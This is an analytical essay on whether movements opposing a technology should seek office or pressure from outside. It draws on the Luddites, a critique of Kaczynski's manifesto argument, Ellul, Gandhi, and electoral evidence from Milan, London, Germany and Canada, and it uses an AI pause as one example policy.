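# Political power or outside pressure: strategic choices for movements that oppose a technology

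## What it means to seek power or to stay outside the state

Political movements have tried to stop, delay or restrict many technologies, including textile machinery, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Each movement has had to decide how to deal with the state. It can run for office and legislate, try to influence the people who govern, or stay outside and put pressure on companies and officials through protest, boycott and publicity. Working within the institutions that make the decision is an insider strategy, and applying pressure from outside them is an outsider strategy. Many movements combine the two, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812.

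### Petitioners and machine-breakers, 1811–12

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties made stockings on frames that most of them rented, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. In the early 1800s, as piece rates were falling, some hosiers turned to wider frames that produced flat cloth, which less skilled workers could cut and sew into cheap stockings known as cut-ups. In *Engines of Mischief*, Randall (2006) describes how knitters in the village of Arnold first pulled the jack-wires out of the frames they objected to, which disabled them without lasting damage. The hosiers did not give in, and on 11 March 1811 a crowd broke fifty frames there.

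This worked for a while. On 26 March the Nottingham hosiers met, condemned the attacks, and recommended that the whole trade pay the old prices for fully fashioned work. The agreement seems to have held through the summer and then collapsed. Frame-breaking resumed in November and won further concessions, including a price list closer to what the workmen wanted and sixpence more a pair from some makers of silk hose. The workmen published the names of the silk firms that had agreed, implying that their frames were now safe. But the hosiers' meetings could not bind firms that ignored them, and when it became clear that many firms would, the breaking started again.

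The knitters next asked for an Act of Parliament, which could have bound all employers. Their committee, led by Gravenor Henson, gathered more than 10,000 signatures within days in April 1812 and lobbied at Westminster, where Henson thought they had "only Dr Smith's Disciples to contend with", meaning the followers of Adam Smith. The select committee's July report, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012), accepted that employers were making various deductions from the men's pay. But it advised the House to drop the clauses on hosiery and keep some rules for the lace trade, as an experiment that would lapse in 1815. The Lords rejected the bill on 24 July.

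The law at first protected the croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. Binfield (2004) notes in *Writings of the Luddites* that a statute had forbidden the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of the cloth, since the reign of Edward VI. A modern introduction to the House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* of 1806 explains that textile workers wanted Parliament to enforce such laws, while manufacturers opposed them as restrictions on free competition. Parliament repealed the old regulations in 1809.

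In February 1812 the croppers began smashing shearing frames with hammers, because the machines threatened to end their trade. By early April most of the small masters who had bought frames had dismantled them or lost them. But at Rawfolds, a large mill, the owner and a party of soldiers beat off an armed assault and fatally wounded two of the attackers. As long as the large mills kept working, Randall points out, small masters had to choose between bringing the machines back and losing their business. Some croppers then turned to murder and shot the mill owner William Horsfall.

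The government responded with troops and the death penalty. *The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812 made destroying a stocking frame punishable by death until March 1814. The penalty had been fourteen years' transportation, and in the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, opponents complained that the existing law had not produced one conviction. Witnesses who would not talk when the penalty was transportation seemed unlikely to talk when it was death, and the town clerk of Nottingham reported the same fear from his own informers. In Randall's judgement, the Act did prove useless for prosecution, but together with the troops it changed the mood in the Midlands. Perhaps 35,000 regulars and militia were eventually available across the three disturbed regions, and the mass hangings of January 1813 ended the movement.

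The machine-breakers won higher prices for some months, and in Yorkshire the small masters did not put their frames back. Binfield lists "some wage and usage concessions" among the reasons the attacks stopped, alongside repression, cheaper food and the end of the wartime restrictions on trade, so it is hard to credit machine-breaking with much that lasted. The petitioners won nothing in law. Randall thinks that continuing disorder, including an attempt on a hosier's life that April, helped the hosiers defeat the bill. That may be right about the Commons, but none of the four speakers in the Lords debate, which Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reproduces, mentioned the violence. They objected to regulating trade at all, and a peaceful campaign would have met the same objection.

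### From withdrawal to governing alone

The knitters could not seek office themselves. The law required members of the Commons to own land worth hundreds of pounds a year. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, recounts the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's finding that British popular politics moved indoors, into mass parties and elections, as Parliament became more democratic. A modern movement therefore has more options, though how many depends on its political opportunity structure, meaning how open the political system is to challengers and how able it is to carry out decisions. Roughly in order of closeness to government, they are:

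1. Withdrawal into a separate community. Members live without the technology and need nobody's vote. The Old Order Amish of North America do this, with each congregation deciding which machines to admit. It takes discipline and a tolerant state: the US Supreme Court had to exempt Amish children from schooling beyond the eighth grade in 1972. It also does nothing about a technology whose harms reach people who never use it.
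2. Protest. A group can start quickly and needs no official's permission. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, and the company gave way within weeks. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, counts this as a significant victory, while warning that a politician's private intervention could also have caused it. Protesters have to keep turning out, and a target can take back what it has conceded, as the hosiers did.
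3. Lobbying. This gives a movement some say over the actual wording of a law. It costs money and expertise, and the lobbyist has to look reasonable. Henson made a point of criticising machine-breaking in public.
4. Referendum campaigns. Where the constitution allows them, campaigners can get a decision on a single question without having to run anything else. They need a majority, and afterwards they depend on a government that may have opposed them to carry out the result.
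5. Parliamentary seats without ministers. Members get a platform, access to information and, when the numbers are close, votes that others need. In exchange the movement must find candidates and take positions on pensions, schools and much else that its supporters may disagree about.
6. A junior place in a coalition. The party runs a ministry or two and can threaten to leave. It has to vote for its partners' programme as well as its own, and it shares the blame for both.
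7. Governing alone. The party controls legislation, the budget and enforcement. It needs a majority, and it answers for everything that happens. The discredit argument, which holds that voters will blame such a party for the hardship its restrictions cause and turn against its cause, applies here most directly.

A movement can occupy several of these positions at once, as the knitters did when they protested and lobbied within weeks of each other. The last position is not obviously the goal. Only from the sixth position does a movement hold office, meaning that it has ministers or a governing majority. The step from the fifth to the sixth is probably the largest on the scale because office brings responsibility.

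In work published in 1990, the political scientist Kaare Strøm gave an account of why a party might hesitate to enter government. He said that parties seek policy, office and votes. Policy means getting the state to do what the party wants. Politicians may value office for its own sake or as a way to get policy, and votes matter because they lead to the other two. These goals conflict. A small party that joins a coalition gains office, but it may have to give up policy to get in and may lose votes at the next election for what the coalition does. Strøm used this conflict to explain minority governments, which look odd if every party wants office as soon as it can get it. If a party can shape laws from the opposition benches and expects to lose votes by governing, staying out can be the sensible choice.

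A protest movement starts out seeking policy change and little else. Once it runs candidates, it also needs votes, and once it has ministers, some of its leaders have jobs to lose. When members disagree over whether to enter politics, they are often arguing about these new incentives as much as about tactics.

### Four aims

Which position makes sense also depends on what the movement wants. It may want to end industrial technology as a whole, ban one technology, pause its development or limit its use. Critics, and sometimes supporters, confuse these very different demands. "Luddite" now suggests the first, though the Luddites themselves wanted something much narrower.

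The best-known modern advocate of ending industrial technology is Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with bombs. MacLean (2016), in *Dying to Communicate*, describes him as looking to revolutionaries to bring this about. Ending industry would harm everyone, including his supporters, because food, heating and medicine depend on it. A state probably could not enforce such a programme either, because its army and tax office run on the technology it would be abolishing. Giving up much of that technology within a single community, as the Amish do, is a far smaller undertaking.

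The croppers wanted, in effect, a ban on one machine. The cost would have fallen on the owners who had paid for shearing frames and on buyers of cloth, while the benefit would have gone mainly to the croppers. Such a ban needs something with the power of a state behind it, because firms that ignore it can undersell those that comply. In Yorkshire the croppers enforced it for a few weeks by threatening night raids, but only against workshops too small to defend themselves. A statute is not enough either, since the use of gig mills had been expanding rapidly for years before Parliament repealed the law against them.

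The framework knitters wanted a limit on use. They accepted wide frames that made pantaloons but objected to wide frames that made stockings, and when they stormed one hosier's house at Bulwell, they smashed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. A declaration of theirs in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* cites a charter of Charles II as authority to destroy frames that produced goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". The Earl of Lauderdale told the Lords that buyers of cheap stockings would pay for such a limit. In the debate, which Luddite Bicentenary reproduces, he compared the bill to outlawing worsted and thread stockings on the theory that everybody would then wear silk. The knitters thought the shoddy goods were ruining the trade's reputation and would eventually cost everyone in it more. But Lauderdale had a point about prices, and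 it applies whenever a limit removes the cheapest version of something. Limits are also harder to enforce than bans, because an inspector has to know what a machine is making as well as that it exists.

A pause lets existing users keep what they have. The losses fall on developers and on people who would have benefited from the next version, many of whom do not know that they would have. A pause does not always require the state. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the halt held without legislation until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines the following year. The field was small then and had little to sell. Where large investments are at stake, a voluntary halt faces the same problem as the hosiers' price list.

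A movement's choice of aim can decide a vote. On the same day in September 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear power stations and rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power.

### What counts as success

The American sociologist William Gamson proposed two measures of what a movement has achieved. Acceptance means that its opponents or the authorities come to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claims to represent. New advantages means that those people get some of what the movement demanded. A group can have either without the other. The knitters who petitioned in 1812 got a good deal of acceptance but no advantages. A select committee took evidence on their case, and ministers who voted down their bill praised the motives behind it. The frame-breakers got higher prices, at least for a time, but the state treated them as felons. Gamson called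 acceptance without advantages co-optation, and it is the standard worry about insider strategies.

Gamson applied the measures to 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. According to Giugni's review, single-issue groups did better than groups with several issues, and so did groups that were centralised, bureaucratic and free of factions. Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics tended to succeed more often, while groups that were targets of violence did worse. The Luddites used violence and were also targets of it.

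Gamson's finding about violence is uncertain. Later researchers who reworked his data confirmed parts of the finding, but Jack Goldstone's reanalysis cast serious doubt on the results and put more weight on the political context. Studies of strikes also disagree. Violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 failed more often than peaceful ones, while research on France found the reverse. All of this evidence is correlational, and a group may turn to disruption because it is already strong enough to get away with it.

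The reanalyses were more consistent about goals. Two found that groups did better when they were not trying to displace their opponents, and one also found that groups did better with specific and limited demands. Trying to abolish an industry, unlike trying to limit a technology's use, comes close to trying to displace an opponent. Part of the advantage must be that modest demands are easier to grant, so the result does not prove that a movement with a larger aim would get more of what it wants by asking for less.

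## The argument that winning office would discredit an anti-technology party

Theodore Kaczynski advised people who shared his aim of ending industrial technology to stay out of government. Writing as FC (1995) in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he predicted that a green party would set the cause back if it won control of the United States Congress.

Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics who had moved to a cabin in Montana, murdered three people and wounded 23 with bombs he sent between 1978 and 1995. He told The New York Times and The Washington Post that he would send another bomb, with intent to kill, unless one of them published his manifesto. The Post published it on 19 September 1995, after the Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended doing so.

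Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, admits that discussing ideas spread through violence could help make violence an effective form of publicity. He discusses them anyway because they are already widely known, and he thinks it would be worse for them to circulate without careful criticism. The argument about the green party has to be judged apart from Kaczynski, because it is mostly a prediction about voters that a pacifist could also make. Neither his crimes nor the attention they won him affects whether the prediction is true.

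Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, drew on journals, notes and letters in two archives, including copies of much of what the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin. He traces Kaczynski's critique of technology mainly to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and his account of human nature to the zoologist Desmond Morris, the psychologist Martin Seligman and the biologist René Dubos. Kaczynski took very little from environmentalists. He granted that a rational plan might one day settle environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the technological system because he thought it incompatible with freedom. A real green party might be content with far less than he demanded, so his argument may not apply to it.

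### Paragraphs 193 to 195

Kaczynski describes a revolution against technology and the economy, which need not involve an uprising against any government (paragraph 193). He argues that revolutionaries should probably avoid political power, legal or illegal, until the industrial system is under severe stress and most people regard it as a failure (paragraph 194). In his example, a green party that won office would have to shrink the economy to avoid betraying or diluting its ideology, and ordinary people would face mass unemployment and shortages. Even if "superhumanly skillful management" prevented the worst of this, people would have to give up luxuries to which, he says, they have become addicted. They would vote the party out, and the revolutionaries would have suffered a severe setback. He concludes that revolutionaries should not seek power until people would blame any hardship on the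 system's own failures.

In paragraph 195, Kaczynski considers the worry that a country which gives up technology will fall behind the others. He mocks the fear that Japan will sell more cars than America, but takes more seriously the possibility that dictatorships could come to dominate the world. He proposes attacking the industrial system in every country at once, as far as possible, and accepts the risk of dictators winning because he sees little difference between a democratic industrial system and a dictatorial one. Few voters would agree with him about that. International competition makes governing one country harder for a party, since its voters can watch their neighbours getting richer. But it also gives a movement a reason to want office, because only governments can sign a treaty that binds several countries to the same restriction.

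The reasoning of paragraph 194 has six steps:

1. In office, the party must either carry out its programme or dilute it.
2. Carrying it out causes hardship that comes early and reaches most people.
3. Voters blame the party for this hardship, and not the technology.
4. They remove the party from office.
5. The cause ends up worse off than if the party had never governed.
6. So the movement should stay out of office until people blame hardship on the technology itself.

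The first five steps are forecasts, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Someone who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance. Kaczynski did write "probably", but he was generally more confident than his own views allowed. In his later book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), he argued that no society can accurately predict its own behaviour over any considerable period, which Moen points out fits badly with Kaczynski's certainty about where industrial society is heading.

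### Objections and replies

A party that moves slowly can often avoid choosing between carrying out its programme and diluting it. It can begin with measures that cause little hardship and spread the harsher ones over decades. Kaczynski allows elsewhere in the manifesto that the revolution might take a few decades. He would reply to a gradualist that modern technology is a single system, so anyone who keeps some of it ends up keeping most of it. He compares humanity with technology to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine. The claim that technology is a single system looks too strong, since the Amish accept some machines and refuse others, although they rely on the industrial economy around them. A better reply is that a gradual programme has to survive several elections, and an opponent can offer to cancel it at each one.

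How much hardship follows depends on what the party restricts and how fast, and a government can compensate the people who lose most. This is a good answer for a party with a narrow aim, but a poor one for a party that is shrinking the whole economy, because the tax revenue needed to fund compensation shrinks too. The benefits may take years to appear, and some will go unseen because they are disasters that never happen.

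Kaczynski treats the hardship as a problem only because voters would resent it. Moen's main criticism, which explains why, is that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and almost none of its benefits, such as vaccines, antibiotics and a life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski conceded that disease threatened people in pre-industrial societies but said they could accept it stoically. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not accept their own troubles the same way. The discredit argument is most convincing if the benefits of technology are real, but then voters who threw out the green party would be defending their interests, and the party may well deserve to lose. Calling those voters addicts does not answer their objection.

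Kaczynski is probably right that voters would blame the green party if it set out to shrink the economy, although they do not blame every hardship on the government. Most people in Britain put up with food rationing during the Second World War because they could see what it was for. The green party would have won the election on its programme, so it could at least say that it had warned everyone. If it controlled only Congress, the president could veto its bills and might take some of the blame. But a war is a very visible reason for going without, and a party that restricts a technology before the technology has obviously failed has no comparable reason to point to. British rationing became much less popular once the war was over. Voters would also find it easy to blame a new law for the shortages that followed, because they would know when it was passed and who passed it.

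It is less certain that voters would then remove the party. They might dislike the opposition even more, or the economy might recover before the election, though members of the House of Representatives face election every two years, which leaves little time for a recovery. Governing parties also lose votes on average whatever their policies, an effect political scientists call the cost of governing, so a defeat would not prove that the restriction caused it. A defender of Kaczynski can accept all this, because nearly every party eventually loses office. But since defeat is so common, the argument has to depend on how defeat would affect the cause.

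The argument is weakest where Kaczynski calls the party's defeat a severe setback, because he does not compare it with what would have happened if the party had never governed. Without the party in office, the technology would have kept spreading, perhaps to the point of lock-in, where so much depends on it that restricting it has become very costly. Laws also often outlast the governments that passed them, and a firm that has closed a line of business may not reopen it. The best reply on his behalf is that a failed government becomes the standard example against the cause, at home and abroad, for a generation.

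That reply is stronger for someone with Kaczynski's aims. He thought that a complete collapse would be close to permanent. In the manifesto he argues that a village craftsman can build a water wheel, but a refrigerator needs factory-made parts and electricity, so a society that lost such things for a generation or so would need centuries to rebuild them. A new government could restart an economy that had only shrunk fairly quickly. If only collapse counts as success, a term in office achieves nothing to offset the damage to the movement's reputation. A movement that values partial gains has no reason to judge a term in office this way.

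Even if all five forecasts are right, it does not follow that the movement should wait. The failure it is waiting for may never come, or may come too late to help. People in a crisis may also want more technology, as when a blackout leads them to demand more power stations. A movement that refuses to govern can still lobby, campaign in referendums, or hold seats in parliament without joining the government. Paragraph 194 does not discuss these options, which all expose a movement to less blame than governing does.

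According to Moen's summary, Kaczynski later answered that a small committed group should prepare in advance, because people's desperation and anger soon turn into apathy unless revolutionaries organise them. That is sensible, but if people come to blame technology only after organisers have persuaded them to, a party in office could try to persuade them too.

### Three imagined parties

Much of the argument's force comes from Kaczynski's use of an extreme programme as his example. Suppose instead that three different parties each win a governing majority.

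- The contraction party shrinks the economy by 3 per cent a year, much as Kaczynski's green party would.
- The prevention party bans a technology that nobody yet relies on, such as editing the genes of embryos so that their descendants inherit the changes.
- The ceiling party lets people go on using the existing systems of some kind but forbids more powerful ones. An AI pause, meaning a halt to developing AI systems beyond a stated level of capability, would take this form.

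| Step | Contraction party | Prevention party | Ceiling party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry out the programme or dilute it | Holds | No real dilemma | Holds, mostly through pressure to raise the ceiling |
| 2. Early, widespread hardship | Holds | Fails | Fails for users, holds for developers |
| 3. Voters blame the party | Probably holds | Little to blame it for | Holds if a recession coincides |
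| 4. Voters remove it | Probably holds | No likelier than for other governments | Depends on the rest of its record |
| 5. The cause ends up worse off | Holds if only abolition counts | Probably fails | Fails if delay was the aim |
| 6. Better to wait | Only if the system is going to fail visibly | Fails | Fails if the danger lies in the next systems |

After four years the contraction party would have shrunk the economy by more than 11 per cent. American output fell by about 4 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so this fall would be nearly three times as deep, and the government would have caused it deliberately. It is hard to imagine the party surviving that. Some of its changes might last, such as the closure of an industry that nobody reopens, but that would be little consolation if the party wanted abolition.

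The prevention party can carry out its whole programme with one statute, and nobody loses a job or anything else they already have. Some people do lose a future benefit, and families with an inherited disease would know it. In a passage Moen quotes, Kaczynski expected few people to resist a genetic technique that eliminated hereditary disease. The party would therefore face sympathetic opponents, though probably not many. Many countries already prohibit inherited gene editing, and there is no obvious case of a government losing office over it. If the party later lost power because of taxes or a scandal, the ban could easily survive, since no established industry would be asking for repeal. The ban would be harder to sustain if other countries adopted the technology and it worked, because voters would see the benefits they were missing, and those benefits would grow each year. Waiting is bad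 advice for this party because a technology is easiest to ban before it has customers.

The ceiling party is the hardest to judge. Its policy, like any pause, spares existing users and costs developers most, but if the country had been counting on developers' investment for growth, the losses could spread to wages and pensions. A recession with other causes would still look like the party's fault, and the party could not prove that it had prevented a disaster. It would also have to keep deciding what counts as more powerful, and firms would press it to raise the limit each time.

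A later government could easily repeal the ceiling if firms had kept their staff and equipment. Whether this supports Kaczynski's argument depends on what the party wanted. If it wanted time for safety research or negotiations with other countries, four years in office would have provided that time. The cause could be better off even if the next government repealed the ceiling immediately, provided that somebody had used the time well and firms had not stored up improvements to release all at once.

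### Ellul and Gandhi on refusing office

Other people have turned down office for reasons unrelated to being blamed for hardship. Jacques Ellul argued in *The Political Illusion* (1965) that politicians cannot steer technique, his term for the search for the most efficient method in every field of human activity. Patrick Chastenet, writing in The Ellul Forum's *The Politics of Jacques Ellul* (2006), treats Ellul's six months on the Bordeaux city council, from October 1944 to April 1945, as essential to understanding this view. Ellul came away believing that elected officials were at the mercy of committees, civil servants and experts. In October 1945 he campaigned hard as a parliamentary candidate, on a list that won less than 5 per cent of the vote and no seats. He wanted people to build associations completely independent of the state and able to reject its pressures, its controls "and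 even its gifts".

If Ellul was right, Kaczynski's argument fails, because experts and officials would keep the economy growing and a green party could not shrink it. Voters might punish the party for breaking its promises, but not for causing hardship. So although both arguments are reasons for the party to stay out of office, they do not combine into a stronger case. Fleming reports that Kaczynski had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution before he wrote the manifesto. Kaczynski still thought Congress could put millions of people out of work.

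Ellul's six months on one city council, just after an occupation, are weak evidence for a claim about politics in general. States have also blocked particular technologies, as Swiss voters did with new nuclear power stations in 1990. Ellul could answer that stopping one technology leaves technique as a whole untouched. His claim is therefore a more serious problem for the contraction party than for the other two. The Ellul Forum records that in 1982 he said politics "in its current form" had no effect on technique, but added that he had never said technique could not be mastered.

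Gandhi had a different reason for wanting a movement to leave party politics. On 29 January 1948, the day before a Hindu nationalist assassinated him, he drafted a proposal for the Indian National Congress to disband and become a service organisation, the Lok Sevak Sangh. Congress had led the independence movement and was by then governing India. Gandhi thought that it had won political independence and that a parliamentary machine was the wrong body for the remaining work of making India's 700,000 villages socially, morally and economically independent. Members of the new organisation would live among villagers, wear hand-spun cloth, teach sanitation and stay out of competition between parties. They would also help villagers register to vote, so he was not asking people to give up on elections. The leaders of Congress did not adopt the plan.

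Gandhi's reason for the proposal would have held even if Congress had been certain to keep winning elections. He also made the proposal after a victory, when other people could take over governing. But a movement that has not yet got its restriction into law still needs somebody in office to pass it. Even Gandhi's village workers would have depended on ministers, who could tax or subsidise the cotton mills that competed with hand-spinning.

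Election results can count against Kaczynski's argument without settling Ellul's or Gandhi's. If governments restricted technologies and kept winning elections, Ellul could still say that they had not changed the direction of technique, and Gandhi could still say that the villages needed something other than a governing party.

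## Do voters punish governments for the costs of restricting a technology?

Election results can test the discredit argument's predictions about voters, but only after accounting for the support that parties usually lose while in government. A party that bans a technology and then loses five percentage points would probably have lost some of them without the ban.

### What office costs on its own

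*The Cost of Ruling* (Nannestad and Paldam, 1999) compared 282 elections in 19 established democracies between 1948 and 1997. The average government lost about 2¼ percentage points of the vote over a normal term. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4½ points in parliamentary systems, so many governments gained votes. The average loss also seems to have grown, from around 2 points until the late 1980s to around 5 in the 1990s.

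They think the best explanation is that people mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. A government that helps half the electorate and hurts the other half equally would then lose votes overall. If they are right, a party that restricts a technology will lose votes overall unless the benefits are noticeably larger than the costs.

A small party that joins a coalition can expect to do worse than one that stays out. Heike Klüver and Jae-Jae Spoon studied 219 elections in 28 European countries and found that opposition parties did about 3 per cent better at the next election than junior partners (*Across Europe coalition governments are hurting political parties that join them*, Good Authority). Junior partners have to drop many of their promises, and voters struggle to tell them apart from the prime minister's party. In *Do populist parties lose support when participating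 in government?*, Riera and Pastor (2021) used data compiled by Klüver and Spoon and estimated the loss at 3.2 percentage points for junior partners in general and 7.1 for populist ones.

The populist figure matters because a party founded to fight a technology may well campaign against the whole political establishment. Van Spanje (2012), in *Tegen het establishment of onderdeel van het establishment?*, looked at 18 cases of anti-establishment parties in Western European governments. Their results ranged from a loss of 16.9 points for Austria's Freedom Party in 2002 to a gain of 2.2 for Italy's National Alliance in 1996. On average they lost more than other parties, and neither inexperience nor policy compromises explained the difference. Van Spanje thinks they lose more because they stop looking like outsiders once they govern. However, *Radical right parties in office* (2012) examined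 six parties and concluded that they were no more likely to lose votes than others.

Riera and Pastor also found that populist junior partners lost about as much when the economy grew quickly as when it grew slowly. This counts against the discredit argument, which depends on voters punishing hardship, although presumably none of these governments was trying to shrink the economy. Parties that are new to government don't always lose seats at the next election. The German Greens first joined a federal government in 1998 and gained eight seats at the next election, but the Flemish Greens entered Belgium's government in 1999 and lost all their seats in the federal parliament four years later.

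Suppose a party governs alone for a full term, bans a technology, and falls from 40 per cent of the vote to 34. Subtracting the average loss from governing, 2¼ points, leaves 3¾ points that the ban might explain. Using the higher average from the 1990s leaves only one point. Even with the lower average, about one government in five would lose at least six points if results follow a bell curve with the spread that Nannestad and Paldam report, so the ban may have had nothing to do with the loss. If the party had been a junior partner, the ban might explain 2.8 points. For a populist junior partner, losing six points would be slightly better than average.

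This subtraction is rough. The average already includes governments that did unpopular things, so a loss of exactly 2¼ points shows only that the ban lost the party no more votes than government decisions usually do. *A cruise-and-crash model of the cost of ruling* (Cuzán and Heggen, 2025) argues that the average also wrongly suggests a gradual decline. A preprint on US state governors, also titled *The Cost of Ruling* (2022), found that the governing party's share held steady until the party lost office, when it dropped by 12 points on average. Even a drop of that size after a ban could therefore be quite typical of how governments lose.

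### What happens to opinion after a ban

A movement also needs to know whether people still want the technology restricted. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a model in which the public behaves like a thermostat:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that the public would ideally like, P is the amount it has now, and R is its demand for more, which is negative when the public wants less. Wlezien tested the model on government spending. In a passage quoted in The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010), he reports that people's demand for more spending fell when appropriations increased and grew when appropriations decreased.

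Suppose the strictness of a country's rules on a technology is measured from 0 to 100. The public wants 50 and the rules stand at 20, so demand for stricter rules is +30, and a party wins an election by promising them. If the party raises the rules to 45, demand falls to +5. If it bans the technology completely, the rules rise to 100, demand falls to −50, and the public wants looser rules. In both cases, the public's preferred level is still 50.

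The model therefore predicts that demand for more restriction will fall after any restriction, even a popular one. A newspaper could easily report the drop from +30 to +5 as a backlash. But the cause is discredited only if P* falls, and pollsters cannot tell whether it has by asking only whether the rules should be stricter or looser. They would need to ask people which rules they want. If P* has not fallen, demand for more restriction should recover after a later government repeals the ban.

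All this assumes that people notice the policy. The model also works best on issues where the main parties regularly take opposite sides, so it may not apply to opinion on a new technology until the parties have divided over it.

### Milan's ban on older cars

Some of the best evidence on individual voters comes from Milan. In July 2018 the centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced a weekday daytime ban on the most polluting vehicles in Area B, a zone covering 72 per cent of the city. The ban took effect in stages from February 2019, and the right-wing populist party Lega campaigned against it. In *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023) used a January 2021 YouGov survey of 1,073 car owners in the city to find out how they had voted in the May 2019 European Parliament election.

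People who drive older diesels may differ politically from people who do not, so simply comparing owners of banned and permitted cars could mislead. The ban covered diesel cars built to the Euro 4 emission standard, but not Euro 4 petrol cars or cars of either kind that met the newer Euro 5 standard. The study therefore took the gap in Lega voting between diesel and petrol owners among Euro 4 cars and subtracted the corresponding gap among Euro 5 cars. The difference should be the effect of the ban.

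Owning a banned car raised the chance of voting for Lega by 13.5 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 24.4 per cent. That is the average of six estimates ranging from 9 to 18 points, two of which were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Colantone and colleagues found no similar effect when they compared groups of owners whose cars were not banned, or when they looked at vote switching between elections held before the ban was announced.

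The median owner of a banned car reported losing €3,750, about 17 per cent of the median resident's gross annual income. These owners had not turned against environmental policy, and were more likely than others to express interest in donating to a local anti-smog association. But they were 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was the responsibility of governments and big firms more than of citizens. They seem to have objected both to the size of the cost and to its distribution, since they paid for cleaner air that benefits everyone.

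Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to switch to Lega than owners whose cars the ban did not affect. This is what one would expect if compensation works, but other explanations also fit. Applications opened less than two months before the election, at first only for low-income households, and the survey counted anyone who had received money by January 2021, so some recipients probably voted before they were eligible. People who apply to the council for money may also have been less angry with it to begin with.

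Lega gained votes without any detectable loss for Sala's Democratic Party. About half of the switchers had previously voted for small parties. The study did not measure whether people who liked the ban rewarded the mayor for it. The ban covered about 118,000 vehicles, so if one voter per vehicle reacted like the people in the sample, Lega gained about 16,000 votes in a city of 1.4 million people. Sala won re-election in the first round in October 2021 with more than 57 per cent of the vote.

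Voters sometimes punish governing parties more heavily. Colantone and colleagues cite work by Leah Stokes on Ontario, where the provincial government had made it easier to build wind turbines. The governing party's vote fell by 4 to 10 per cent in precincts with an existing or proposed turbine. That policy promoted a technology instead of restricting one, but it illustrates how angry voters can decide who wins a seat when costs are concentrated in a few places.

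### London's emission charge

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, took a similar risk in August 2023 when he extended the Ultra Low Emission Zone to the whole city. Drivers whose vehicles don't meet its standards pay £12.50 a day to drive there. A month earlier, the Conservatives had narrowly held the parliamentary seat of Uxbridge and South Ruislip after campaigning against the extension, and the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, blamed it for his party's defeat. But in May 2024 Khan won a third term with about 44 per cent of the vote, 11 points ahead of a Conservative who had promised to scrap the extension. His share was almost 4 points higher than his first-preference share in 2021.

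Khan benefited because the Conservatives were governing nationally and were very unpopular, and he might have won by more without the charge. Still, the damage was clearly limited, probably mainly because few drivers had to pay. Transport for London estimated that about nine in ten cars driving in outer London already met the standard, and the city offered grants for scrapping those that did not. Although the charge was highly visible and the campaign against it was loud, most drivers knew by May 2024 that they did not have to pay. Uxbridge had voted before the extension began, when more people could still fear that they would.

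### Germany's heating law

In Germany, the political damage came before anyone had paid anything. In February 2023 the tabloid *Bild* published details of a draft law from the economy ministry, run by the Green politician Robert Habeck. The draft required new heating systems to use at least 65 per cent renewable energy from January 2024, which in practice often meant a heat pump. Households could still keep and repair their existing boilers. *Bild* called the plan "Habeck's heating hammer", and the Free Democrats, who belonged to the same coalition, also attacked it. Support for the far-right AfD rose from about 15 per cent to about 20 per cent over the spring and summer. In September parliament passed a softer version, with later deadlines for most existing buildings, and the government offered subsidies of up to 70 per cent.

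Since the backlash came before households had to pay, it must have been a reaction to the costs people expected and to the campaign. The government made the campaign easier by letting the debate start before it had settled the subsidies. Opponents could quote the full price of a heat pump, and few households could work out what they would owe after subsidies. Inflation and immigration also helped the AfD that year, so the law does not account for all of its rise.

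In the February 2025 election the Greens fell from nearly 15 per cent to under 12, a loss of about 3 points, which is almost exactly the average for a junior coalition partner. The Free Democrats, who had fought the heating law from inside the government, lost about 7 points and all their seats. The Social Democrats, who led the coalition, lost about 9. It is hard to see an effect of the heating law in these results. The Greens had been polling above their 2021 result before the row over the law, so they may have missed out on a gain. The damage to the policy was clearer, since the next coalition promised in its founding agreement to abolish the law.

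### Canada's carbon charge

In April 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a charge on fuel in provinces that had no equivalent, and returned about 90 per cent of the money to households. The rebate did not depend on how much fuel a household bought, so those that used little gained money. The Parliamentary Budget Officer calculated that most households got back more than they paid directly. In principle, this avoided the problem Milan had.

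The governing Liberals fell from 39.5 to 33.1 per cent of the vote at the election that October. In Nannestad and Paldam's figures, the average Canadian government loses 4 points. The Liberals lost 2.4 points more than that, but Canadian results vary so much that a gap of that size means little. They lost another half a point in 2021 and stayed in office. Then inflation rose, and the Conservatives under Pierre Poilievre made "axe the tax" their best-known slogan. When Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, he cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. The Liberals won the election later in April with almost 44 per cent. Removing the charge deprived the Conservatives of a good slogan, but Trudeau's departure and President Trump's threats against Canada also changed the campaign, and nobody can say how much each affected the result.

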